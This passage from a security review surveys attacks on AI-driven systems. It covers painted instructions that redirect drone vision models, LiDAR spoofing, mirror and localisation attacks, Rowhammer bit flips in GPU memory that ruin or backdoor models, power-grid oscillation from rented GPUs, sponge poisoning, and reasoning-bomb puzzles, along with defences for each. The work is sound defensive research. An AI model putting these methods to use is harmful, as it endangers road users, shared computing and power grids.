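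This black-box attack needs no access to the vehicle. The attacker tests wordings beforehand on the same model, offline or through limited remote access. For example, the owner of a rooftop can display any message there to a drone looking for somewhere to land. The attacker may want to send the drone off course or into an unsafe manoeuvre, which is an integrity attack, or to make it abandon its task, which is an availability attack.

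Written instructions avoid much of the difficulty of making a physical adversarial example. People design lettering to be legible from a distance and at an angle, and the models have learned to read it under those conditions. Defences that search for unnatural patterns have little to detect, because a painted instruction looks like any other sign. Paying more attention to text makes sense for a model that only chooses between known signs, but it could make a model that follows instructions more vulnerable.

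Limiting what the model can make the vehicle do would probably be safer. If separate software checks each manoeuvre against a map and a distance sensor, a misleading sign cannot by itself send a drone into a wall. Hu and colleagues recommended a similar check for software agents with planted backdoors. Checking manoeuvres would help less against a written instruction to turn back, since turning back is usually safe.

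### False laser echoes

A distance sensor can be deceived too. Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which sends out pulses of invisible laser light and times their echoes. The distance to an object is

*d* = *c*·Δ*t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means an object 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which software looks for cars and people.

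An attacker can add a fake object to a LiDAR sensor's readings by sending laser pulses timed to arrive when the object's echoes would. This requires knowing where the sensor is pointing at each moment. Removing a real object takes a cruder method, in which the attacker floods the sensor with pulses stronger than the true echoes so that it records scattered, random distances where the object should be. Researchers call both methods LiDAR spoofing, although this kind of removal is closer to jamming.

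Until recently, experimenters had spoofed LiDAR only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, from no more than 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported a much more demanding test in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. On a private road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. Their spoofing device stood at the roadside, 10 metres beyond the pedestrian. It located the car from up to 110 metres away by detecting the LiDAR's laser light, then turned to follow it.

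They made four runs at each speed with each of two recent sensors, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. They used the ordinary removal attack on the Horizon. The AT128 has a protection called pulse fingerprinting, so they used an attack adapted to defeat it. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian during the attack when the car was travelling at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
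|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the 20-metre mark because a car at 60 km/h needs about that distance to brake, but this leaves out reaction time. A car that takes one second to react travels another 17 metres before braking, so it needs to detect the pedestrian from about 37 metres away. The attack worked well on both sensors at that range.

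In the last row, the attack on the AT128 apparently added nothing at 20 to 30 metres. Its success rate was 50%, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness at close range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the sensor's light and so did not fire.

Attackers can add false objects only if a LiDAR's scanning pattern is predictable, and many newer LiDARs prevent this by varying their timing at random. Against an older sensor without random timing, the Velodyne VLP-32c, the team placed a false wall of about 1,000 points 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car as it travelled at 60 km/h. Random timing does not stop the removal attack, because its constant flood of pulses needs no synchronisation.

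Pulse fingerprinting protects better against removal attacks. The sensor appears to send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between them, and accept only echoes with the same gap. In stationary tests, the ordinary attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted sensors. The pedestrian tests suggest that an attacker has to remove about 95% to hide an object reliably. A third sensor's fingerprint was too simple to stop even the ordinary attack.

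The attackers then sent pulses so rapidly that some of the gaps between them matched the sensor's fingerprint by chance. They fired only while the sensor was facing the object they wanted to hide, because the laser would otherwise overheat and weaken. This removed 96% of the points from one of the two better-protected sensors and 100% from the other. Fingerprinting therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. More elaborate fingerprints would need more laser power, which manufacturers have to limit to protect people's eyes.

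The high-speed car only recorded what its sensor detected and was not controlled by driving software. In a separate test at 5 km/h, a vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. The device's parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment cost roughly $11,000 more.

Sato and colleagues suggest that cars check the point cloud for the random scatter that removal attacks leave, and slow down when they detect it. This is sensible, because a car that detects a sensor failure is much safer than one that treats the road as empty. But it also lets an attacker slow traffic at will. Adding cameras and radar would help, though an attacker may be able to deceive those too.

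### Mirrors

An attacker can deceive LiDAR with a mirror instead of a laser. When a pulse hits the mirror, it bounces away, hits another object and may return by the same route. The sensor calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it registers a phantom object behind the mirror. The phantom's distance from the sensor is the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the real object. If the mirror instead sends the light towards the sky or the ground, the sensor fails to detect whatever is behind the mirror.

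Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors in a car park to hide a real object and to create a false one. They put a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead, and the cone vanished from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried. They then used an array of mirror tiles, costing about $60, to create a phantom object at a junction. With two tiles, the detection software reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a vehicle at 65% confidence, and with six, at 74%. A car driving itself at 8 km/h stopped for the phantom.

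Pulse fingerprinting should not help against mirror attacks, because every echo comes from one of the sensor's own pulses. Checks for consistency over time, which look for objects that appear or jump in ways real objects cannot, may not help much either. They suit laser attacks that succeed only in scattered scans, but a phantom from a fixed mirror can persist and move smoothly as the car approaches. Autoware's mapping software accumulated the false points over several scans, which made the phantom look more solid.

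Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warm road and no heat where the phantom vehicle should have been. The demonstration is useful, but the method is not yet a reliable defence. The contrast shrinks on hot days, and small or distant mirrors are hard to see at the camera's low resolution. A concrete block or a car parked overnight may also be as cool as its surroundings, so ignoring objects without heat could be dangerous.

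Comparing LiDAR with an ordinary camera would catch some of these tricks, but designers must still decide how the car should respond when the two disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it will brake for phantoms. If it waits for both to agree, it may hit a real obstacle that one of them has missed.

### Losing track of position

Many autonomous vehicles also use LiDAR to estimate their position. The software shifts and rotates each new point cloud to best fit the previous ones or a stored map, and calculates the position from that movement. False points can distort this fit and make the estimate wrong. A car can touch the lane line after drifting just 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

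Random interference with lidar has little effect on localisation, because the software can usually find a good fit from the points that remain. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for places where the software depends on a few features on one side, such as an open area with a single building. In simulation, removing lidar points from a well-chosen attack position caused an average location error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from a random position.

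They then tried it outdoors on a small ground vehicle, with three common positioning programs. Removing points shifted the estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding points shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The simulations had predicted that adding points would do more harm, but the team's equipment could not inject as many points as they had simulated.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The vehicle used LiDAR alone, without satellite navigation or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The researchers had also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, so it could not use distant landmarks. They suggested that combining LiDAR with inertial sensors might make the system more resilient.

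A year later, the same group weakened that suggestion in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). They attacked three positioning programs in places full of walls and other features. Two of the programs already combine LiDAR with inertial data. The researchers shaped the false wall to keep pushing the position estimate in the same direction, and moved it gradually enough that the software did not discard it as an error. In simulation, 87.2% of attacks caused a position error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

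In real indoor trials, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. That figure comes from running the programs 100 times on each set of recorded sensor data, with different random starting values. It is therefore good evidence that the result does not depend on the software's randomness, but weaker evidence of how often a fresh attack would succeed. The attack also requires a known scanning pattern, so LiDARs with random timing or fingerprinting would probably resist it.

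The group's proposed defence estimates the vehicle's direction and speed from the inertial sensors alone, instead of blending their data with the LiDAR's, and compares the result with the LiDAR estimate. If the two disagree too much, the system discards the LiDAR position, continues on inertial data alone, and restarts the LiDAR positioning after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors that attacks caused.

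This defence is cheap because most autonomous vehicles already carry the sensors. But it has only been shown to stop abrupt errors, and an attacker who shifted the position slowly might stay below the alarm threshold. Inertial estimates also drift, so a vehicle cannot rely on them for long. The threshold is also harder to set when the designers do not know the route in advance.

### Sound, radio waves and infrared light

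The inertial cross-check relies on motion sensors, which sound can disrupt even though laser light cannot. Small gyroscopes measure rotation with a vibrating structure, and sound at the right pitch shakes it, so the flight controller corrects for a rotation that is not happening. Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), found that seven of 15 gyroscope models responded to sound from an ordinary loudspeaker. Of the two drones they tested with vulnerable gyroscopes, one crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying, which suggests that a drone's design can limit the effect of a bad sensor reading.

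Radio waves can alter an image after light has reached the camera's sensor, by inducing false signals in the electronics. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2022), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used this method to control the brightness of individual pixels and disrupt an automatic barcode scanner. The attacker does not need a clear view of the camera, so covering or hiding the lens does not prevent the attack. The usual remedy is metal shielding.

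Some cameras also register infrared light that people cannot see. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues shone infrared lasers onto road signs. Sign-reading models misread the signs in up to 100% of indoor tests with a stationary camera and in at least 80.5% of outdoor tests from a moving vehicle. A detector that looks for the physical traits of laser reflections caught 96% of the attacks. An infrared filter over the lens would block most of this light, though it can reduce how much the camera sees in the dark.

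## Laboratory experiments on chips, memory and power supply

A model trained on clean data and given accurate sensor readings can still fail if its hardware malfunctions. The model's parameters are stored in a memory chip, and a fault that changes one of them also changes every later output that depends on it, until someone reloads them.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

Most parameters are weights, by which the model multiplies its inputs. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit floating-point format, with one bit for the sign *S*, five for the exponent *E* and ten for the fraction *F*. The value of the weight is

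(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *F*/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, *S* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. It then dominates its part of the calculation, which passes a huge value on to the later layers. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005, a change too small to notice.

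Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Trained weights are nearly always in that range, so almost all of them have this weak point.

A bit flip does much less damage to an 8-bit integer weight. The model stores a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale that many weights share. If the largest weight in the group is 1, the scale is 1/127, and the model stores 0.5 as 64. The worst possible flip turns 64 into −64, which changes the weight from about 0.5 to about −0.5. No single flip can change a weight by much more than the size of the largest weight in its group, so an attacker would generally need several well-chosen flips. However, the scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there would distort every weight that shares it.

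### How Rowhammer works

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading any bit means opening its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. A program that opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes can disturb a neighbouring row enough to flip a bit. The program never accesses the data it corrupts, so the usual rules about where each program may write do not stop it.

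Modern memory has a defence called target row refresh, which tracks the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overwhelm it by opening many decoy rows.

For a decade, Rowhammer was a problem for the memory of ordinary processors. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have separate memory of a different type. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (July 2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer also works on GPU memory. They attacked an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They hammered each of four memory banks (small sections of the card's memory) for about 30 hours and found eight bits in total that would flip.

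Eight bit flips were enough for Lin and colleagues to attack AI models. The attacker first finds a weak cell in their own share of the memory, then frees that memory so that the victim's program stores model weights there. Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing randomly among its 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect. An attack on 32-bit weights failed because none of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

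The 0.08% figure is the best of 50 attempts, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight, but with a favourable flip the five models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy, on average, after eight attempts. The owner of a classifier that is nearly always wrong can find the fault with any simple test and fix it by reloading the model. However, Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors, which would be much harder to notice.

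### From a few flips to a crashed card

Three more attacks followed in April 2026: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Instead of model weights, they targeted the GPU's page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. A flipped bit in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else. All three attacks used such access to take control of the host computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge did this with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the main memory a device can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports success even with the IOMMU on, and describes stealing data and secretly altering code on the GPU.

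All of these attacks produced few bit flips, so error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let memory repair a limited number of errors, was enough to stop them. Nvidia recommended turning it on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC was no longer enough. Its attack concentrates on hammering the rows that do the damage, whereas earlier attacks hammered the decoy rows just as hard. It flips bits at close to the rate of the best attacks on ordinary memory.

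| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Took over the host computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Took over the host computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Took over the host computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Crashed the card and took over the host computer, ECC on |

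More flips also make the attack faster. With ECC off, taking over a computer through its A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's.

### What ECC corrects, detects and misses

ECC on these cards appears to add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the card flips it back. If two bits flip, the pattern matches no single bit, so the card detects an error that it cannot repair. Three flips can produce the same pattern as one flip elsewhere. The card then flips a correct bit, which adds a fourth error, and continues running.

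Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on each of four card models with ECC off. They found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes and two where three had, mostly on one card, an A5000. When they turned ECC on for the A6000, they got 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

Some press coverage mixed up the two sets of tests. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that both the 387 double flips and the successful takeovers on all four models occurred with ECC on. The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three models from a cloud provider that did not offer the setting.

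When one of these cards detects an error it cannot repair, it stops every program and needs a reset. The A6000 crashed about once per hour of hammering. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as an earlier study of cloud GPUs found, the card would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After each such error, the card also permanently replaces the faulty row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, so a ninth error in one bank marks the card as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A real attack may cause crashes somewhat less often, because the researchers bypassed this repair mechanism during their tests.

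ECC still corrected almost all of the bit flips. With ECC off, the same kind of attack flipped more than 57,000 bits in four banks of the A6000. The errors that remained with ECC on mostly caused crashes, so ECC largely turns an integrity attack into an availability attack, which is better for a system that can stop safely.

The takeover with ECC on is harder than the crash and needed about four days of preparation on the A6000. One version exploits the short delay between error detection and the card's shutdown, and it worked only with the IOMMU off. The other works with the IOMMU on but needs a triple bit flip that ECC does not detect, and the researchers found just one.

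### Which cards are at risk, and what protection costs

GPUThor produced no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and common in data-centre GPUs. It also produced none on several other GDDR6 cards, including newer ones. GPUHammer had already failed on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM, and on a laptop card with GDDR6. The Next Web also describes GDDR7 as safe, but the GPUThor paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

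These results are reassuring about the largest models, which mostly run on HBM, but they do not prove that HBM is immune. The researchers had tuned their method to other cards, and on each of these they tested only one gigabyte. Some newer memory also corrects single errors inside the chip, which can hide bit flips from an experimenter. The A100 and its successors can confine an unrepairable error to the program that caused it, so a crash need not affect other users.

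According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, Nvidia now recommends that owners turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each card, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and in the GPUHammer tests it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. Monitoring adds little overhead but misses some errors. The count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and undetected corruption never triggers the replacement of a row. Stronger codes would take more memory and bandwidth. Memory that counts how often programs open each row would address the cause, but owners would have to buy new hardware.

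Only some of these attacks require the attacker to share a card with another user. To corrupt another user's model, the attacker needs that user's data to be in the same memory bank as their own, which happens when users take turns on one card. Giving each customer a whole card prevents this, and so does Nvidia's method of partitioning a card, which gives each user separate memory channels. To take over the host computer, the attacker only needs to run a program on the card, and that program could be an infected software package on a machine with a single owner.

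A car or medical device that runs only its manufacturer's software is therefore a poor target for Rowhammer, unless the attacker has already got code onto it. A hospital that rents time on a shared GPU is more exposed.

### Faults forced by voltage, magnetism or light

An attacker who can get hold of a device has more direct methods. Cameras, drones and medical devices often run their models on small specialised chips called embedded accelerators. A brief dip in the supply voltage slows the chip's circuits, so some results are not ready when the next step begins, and the chip continues with wrong values. A pulse from a small coil held close to the chip induces stray currents, with similar effects. A laser can disturb an area as small as a few memory cells, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's packaging first.

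A fault during a calculation corrupts one answer, while a fault in a stored weight lasts until the device reloads its model. Embedded accelerators often use 8-bit integers, which limits the harm from a single bit flip. Designers can add voltage and light sensors, store checksums that reveal altered weights, or run each calculation twice and compare the results. Repeating calculations is the most general of these defences, but it roughly doubles the computing time or the hardware. All of these attacks need close access to a particular device, so they threaten a captured drone more than a fleet of cars.

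### Renting computers to disturb the power supply

Chips also need steady power, and the programs they run affect how steady it is. When many GPUs train a large model, they alternate between computing at full power and exchanging results. They draw much less power while they wait for each other's results. No GPU can start the next step until it has them, so the GPUs' power demand rises and falls together.

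When *N* GPUs each vary their power draw by *a* watts, the total varies by *N*·*a* if they rise and fall together, but only by about √*N*·*a* if their timing is random, because most of the rises and falls then cancel. For 10,000 GPUs that each vary by 250 watts, the total swing is 2.5 megawatts when synchronised and about 25 kilowatts when random. An attacker who synchronises rented GPUs can therefore cause a large disturbance without using more electricity on average.

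A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and its generators tend to oscillate at certain rates. Regular disturbances near one of those rates make the oscillation grow, as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and have their own, much faster resonances.

Two studies from 2026 examine how an attacker could cause swings in power demand by renting GPUs, without breaking into any system. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, July 2026) covers swings that repeat more than a thousand times a second and could disrupt inverters. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) covers slower swings, repeating at most a few times a second, that could disrupt generators.

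| Study | Set-up | Real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Six models of GPU | Real | Each card's power swung by 103 to 355 watts |
| Ji and colleagues | Six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt test grid with emulated solar panels | Real equipment | Ripple in the backup power unit's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the suggested limit |
| Ji and colleagues | 1,000 GPUs on a 1-megawatt local grid, with 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels | Simulated | Current distortion of 46.8%, and oscillations that grew instead of dying out |
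| Ji and colleagues | European transmission network | Simulated | 1,238 lines disconnected and 81% of the load lost |
| Alexakis and colleagues | One GPU | Real | Power followed slow rhythms closely, but nothing faster than about five cycles a second |
| Alexakis and colleagues | Several processor nodes, without GPUs, of a large supercomputer | Real | Voltage in a laboratory 1 kilometre away oscillated by 0.2 volts |
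| Alexakis and colleagues | 20 servers, scaled up to a 1-gigawatt data centre | Real servers, simulated grid | Demand swung between about 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts |

None of the tests on real equipment caused a blackout or shut down a computer. Ji and colleagues describe a loop in which the disturbance returns to the data centre and cuts off its service, but they calculated this effect from standard relay curves. Under those curves, doubling the current would trip the protection in about two seconds.

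Their distortion figure also sounds worse than it is. Total harmonic distortion compares the unwanted frequencies in a current with the main one:

THD = √(*I*₂² + *I*₃² + …) / *I*₁

Here *I*₁ is the current at the grid's own frequency, and *I*₂, *I*₃ and so on are the currents at multiples of it. By this formula, a THD of 46.8% raises the total current by about 10%, and the heat in a simple resistance by about 22%. That is less than Ji and colleagues suggest in writing that nearly half the current does no useful work. A THD of 46.8% is still harmful, and far above the 13% guideline they cite.

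The simulation of a local grid assumed that all 1,000 GPUs change their power draw at exactly the same time, which is difficult at such speeds. The European blackout started from a disturbance of 2% of the network's load, which on a continental grid is several gigawatts, thousands of times what 1,000 GPUs draw. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that a tenant could cause such a blackout.

The servers' own power supplies also hinder the fast version of the attack. In the tests on the 8-kilowatt grid, they absorbed much of the rapid variation, although some of the disturbance reappeared at lower frequencies further upstream. Alexakis and colleagues argue that rapid swings hardly reach beyond the local system, while slow ones pass through to the transmission network. The measurements support this argument, and the slow attack seems the more serious threat to a large grid.

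The supercomputer test is the best evidence for it, because the effect travelled through a real substation, though it was small, partly because the researchers used only a few nodes. Larger effects come from simulation. In a standard model of a grid with 16 generators, a demand swing of only 5 megawatts pushed one generator's stabiliser to its limit, beyond which it can't damp oscillations properly. When that generator's inertia was reduced, its response peaked at roughly nine times what the simpler theory predicted.

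A 5-megawatt swing would take about 20,000 GPUs at 250 watts each. At the rental prices that Ji and colleagues quote, $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU per hour, renting them would cost roughly $8,000 to $60,000 an hour. A government could easily afford this but would struggle to rent so many GPUs in one region under false names without anyone noticing. An attacker willing to use force against the building or its power lines would need far less computing skill.

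An attacker who also breaks into electrical equipment might need less computing power. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on a data centre with its own solar supply. The attack combined demanding AI requests with altered inverter settings, and the supply's frequency deviated by more than 20%. Neither part caused this alone, so securing the inverters' settings should prevent this particular attack.

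### Oscillations without an attacker

Grid operators already see such problems without any attack. Alexakis and colleagues cite a sustained oscillation that began at a data centre on the network of Dominion Energy, a US power company. The incident shows that a data centre can disturb a real grid. But the oscillation repeated 14.7 times a second, about three times faster than the GPU in their test could follow, so a training rhythm of the kind they studied probably did not cause it.

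Their model suggests that ordinary training could also cause large swings in power demand. When many jobs ran at widely different rhythms, the simulated data centre's demand swung by 12% of its average. When three large jobs with similar rhythms made up 40% of the demand, the swing was 29%, even without coordination. A single job that used the whole data centre produced a swing of 58%. An operator who sees a large oscillation therefore cannot assume it is deliberate, and needs a remedy that works in either case.

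Alexakis and colleagues propose staggering the jobs so that some compute while others wait. In the test with 20 servers, this reduced the typical (root-mean-square) swing from 199 to 31 megawatts. All the jobs must run at the same rhythm or at multiples of it, so some have to be slowed down. In a simulation with two data centres, one job ran 6% slower and the pair kept 96.8% of their combined output. The method works with moderately irregular jobs, but the operator must be able to delay customers' work, and some customers may object.

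Other remedies use more energy or require more equipment. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have jointly described ways to smooth the power demand of training, including batteries in the server racks and software that shapes each GPU's demand. Alexakis and colleagues say that shaping GPU demand wastes substantial energy, and that storage and other equipment on the grid side needs substantial investment. Ji and colleagues also recommend batteries, supercapacitors and filters, but give no costs.

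Fast swings are also hard to detect. A typical rack monitor takes about one reading a second, so it averages out swings that repeat thousands of times a second. In tests by Ji and colleagues, sensors that picked up electromagnetic emissions from the power line and the GPU's voltage regulator detected the attack much better than routine monitoring did. A data centre would have to add such sensors.

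## Load experiments that exhaust a model's computing capacity

An attacker can also overload a model through its ordinary inputs, without touching the hardware or the power supply. Network floods, such as those against AI companies, do this by sending huge numbers of requests. The attacks in this section need far fewer, because each request makes the model do much more work than is normal for its size.

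Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, trace most such attacks to a stage in the system that takes longer the more items it receives. The attacker finds a way to send that stage more items, which can be pieces of text, possible obstacles on a road or steps of reasoning. The final answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack.

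### Sponge examples

Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation from a language model. The model first splits text into tokens. Common words are single tokens, but rare or misspelt words need several, so one typing mistake in a 16-letter word can raise its count from four tokens to seven. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

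A research team exploited this in 2020 with the first sponge examples. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how much time or energy each one takes. It keeps the tenth that take the most, combines and slightly alters them to make a new pool, and repeats. This works even as a black-box attack, because the attacker only has to time the answers.

The best sponge examples raised the energy use of language models by up to 26 times and their response time by up to 30 times. (*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) gives roughly 30 times for both.) The team also tested Microsoft Azure's translation service, where an input of only 50 characters took up to six seconds instead of about one millisecond. This 6,000-fold slowdown is so large partly because the normal response was so fast. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The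 researchers sent one request at a time, so they did not show that other customers had to wait.

Image classifiers proved much harder to slow down because they resize every picture to the same dimensions and then do almost the same calculations each time. Sponge images raised energy use by only 1% to 3% in a simulation of a chip that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many of the values inside a neural network are zero, and an image that produces fewer zeros reduces the saving.

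### Models poisoned to waste energy

Sponge poisoning removes much more of that saving. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) interfered with training so that the finished model used more energy on every input, which almost cancelled the benefit of the specialised chips. The attacker needed to control only a few updates to the model, as a dishonest training company or a participant in federated learning might.

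*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extends the attack to the processors in mobile devices, where wasted energy drains the battery. It describes the loss of accuracy as unnoticeable, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the poisoning. Cinà and colleagues found that cleaning such a model may be too expensive for most users. Measuring a new model's energy use before installing it should be cheaper, since this attack has no hidden trigger and affects ordinary inputs. But the owner would need an unpoisoned model of the same design for comparison.

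The possible damage is also limited, because the attack can take away only what the chip saves by skipping zeros. Ordinary GPU programs generally do not skip them, according to Gu and colleagues' survey.

### Cars that notice obstacles too late

An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes around each object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by comparing boxes in pairs. For *n* boxes this takes up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. If an attacker alters the image so that the detector proposes ten times as many boxes, this step can take about a hundred times as long, even though the detector still finds every real object.

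*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks that used such phantom boxes to make detection up to ten times slower, and cites delay attacks on LiDAR perception. Many newer camera detectors avoid the problem because they have no suppression step and take the same time whatever the image contains. The *TrackFlood* experiments tested whether using such a detector makes the whole system safe.

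A car also has to follow objects from one frame to the next. Its tracking software compares each of the *T* objects it is already following with each of *D* new detections, which makes *T*·*D* pairs. Finding the best overall match can then take time proportional to the cube of the larger of *T* and *D*. Phantom detections increase *D* immediately, and those that persist become tracked objects and increase *T* as well.

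The researchers added one fixed pattern to every frame of recorded driving and timed the software on a small computer like those in vehicles. At 30 frames a second, the software has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. With a pattern too faint for people to notice, detection and tracking together took 9% to 47% longer, and ByteTrack, a common tracker, missed no deadlines. A pattern four times as strong slowed the software 6.9-fold with ByteTrack, which missed 62% of its deadlines. With two other trackers, the slowdown was more than 13-fold and they missed every deadline.

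How much time the system had to spare matters more than the size of the slowdown. Software that normally needs 5 milliseconds can take six times as long and still meet a 33-millisecond deadline, but software that normally needs 30 milliseconds will miss it after slowing by little more than 10%.

These attacks assumed an attacker who knew the detector's internals and could change pixels inside the camera's image. Someone with that much access to a car could just block the image. *SlowPerception* (2024) raises the related objection that nobody can alter every part of a real scene, as earlier work required, and proposes an attack limited to physically possible changes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *SlowTrack* that slowing the detector alone does too little to cause a crash. They attacked detection and tracking together in four camera systems.

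### How a server shares a language model

A language model's answer has no fixed length, so one request can take far more computation than another of the same size. Whether this harms other users depends on how the server divides its time and memory.

The server first processes the whole prompt in one go, a phase called prefill, and produces the first token of the answer. It then produces the rest one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating them at every step, the server stores two sets of numbers for each token, its keys and values, in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token and normally stays in the GPU's memory until the answer is complete. Its size in bytes is

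*M* = 2 · *L* · *n* · *h* · *d* · *b*

where *L* is the number of tokens so far, *n* the number of layers in the model, *h* the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, *d* the length of each key or value, and *b* the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because the server stores both keys and values.

Suppose a model has 36 layers with 8 heads each, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes about 147 kilobytes of memory, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes 4.7 gigabytes. A GPU with 27 gigabytes free could hold about 180 conversations of 1,000 tokens, but only five of 32,000.

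Servers process many requests together so that the GPU can read the model's weights from memory once for all of them. Older servers grouped requests into fixed batches, and no new request could start until the longest answer in the batch was complete. With continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every token, removing finished requests and replacing them with the next ones in the queue.

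### Puzzles that provoke very long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are often much longer than the answer itself. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate what a request costs the provider as

*C* ≈ *κ* · (*L*ᵢₙ + *L*ᵣ + *L*ₒᵤₜ)

where *L*ᵢₙ, *L*ᵣ and *L*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer, and *κ* is the cost per token. This is a simplification, since later tokens cost somewhat more as the cache grows. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee pays the same however large *L*ᵣ becomes, so an attacker can run up the provider's costs cheaply.

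Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors). The puzzles averaged 181 tokens, and the ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens in response. The eight reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens.

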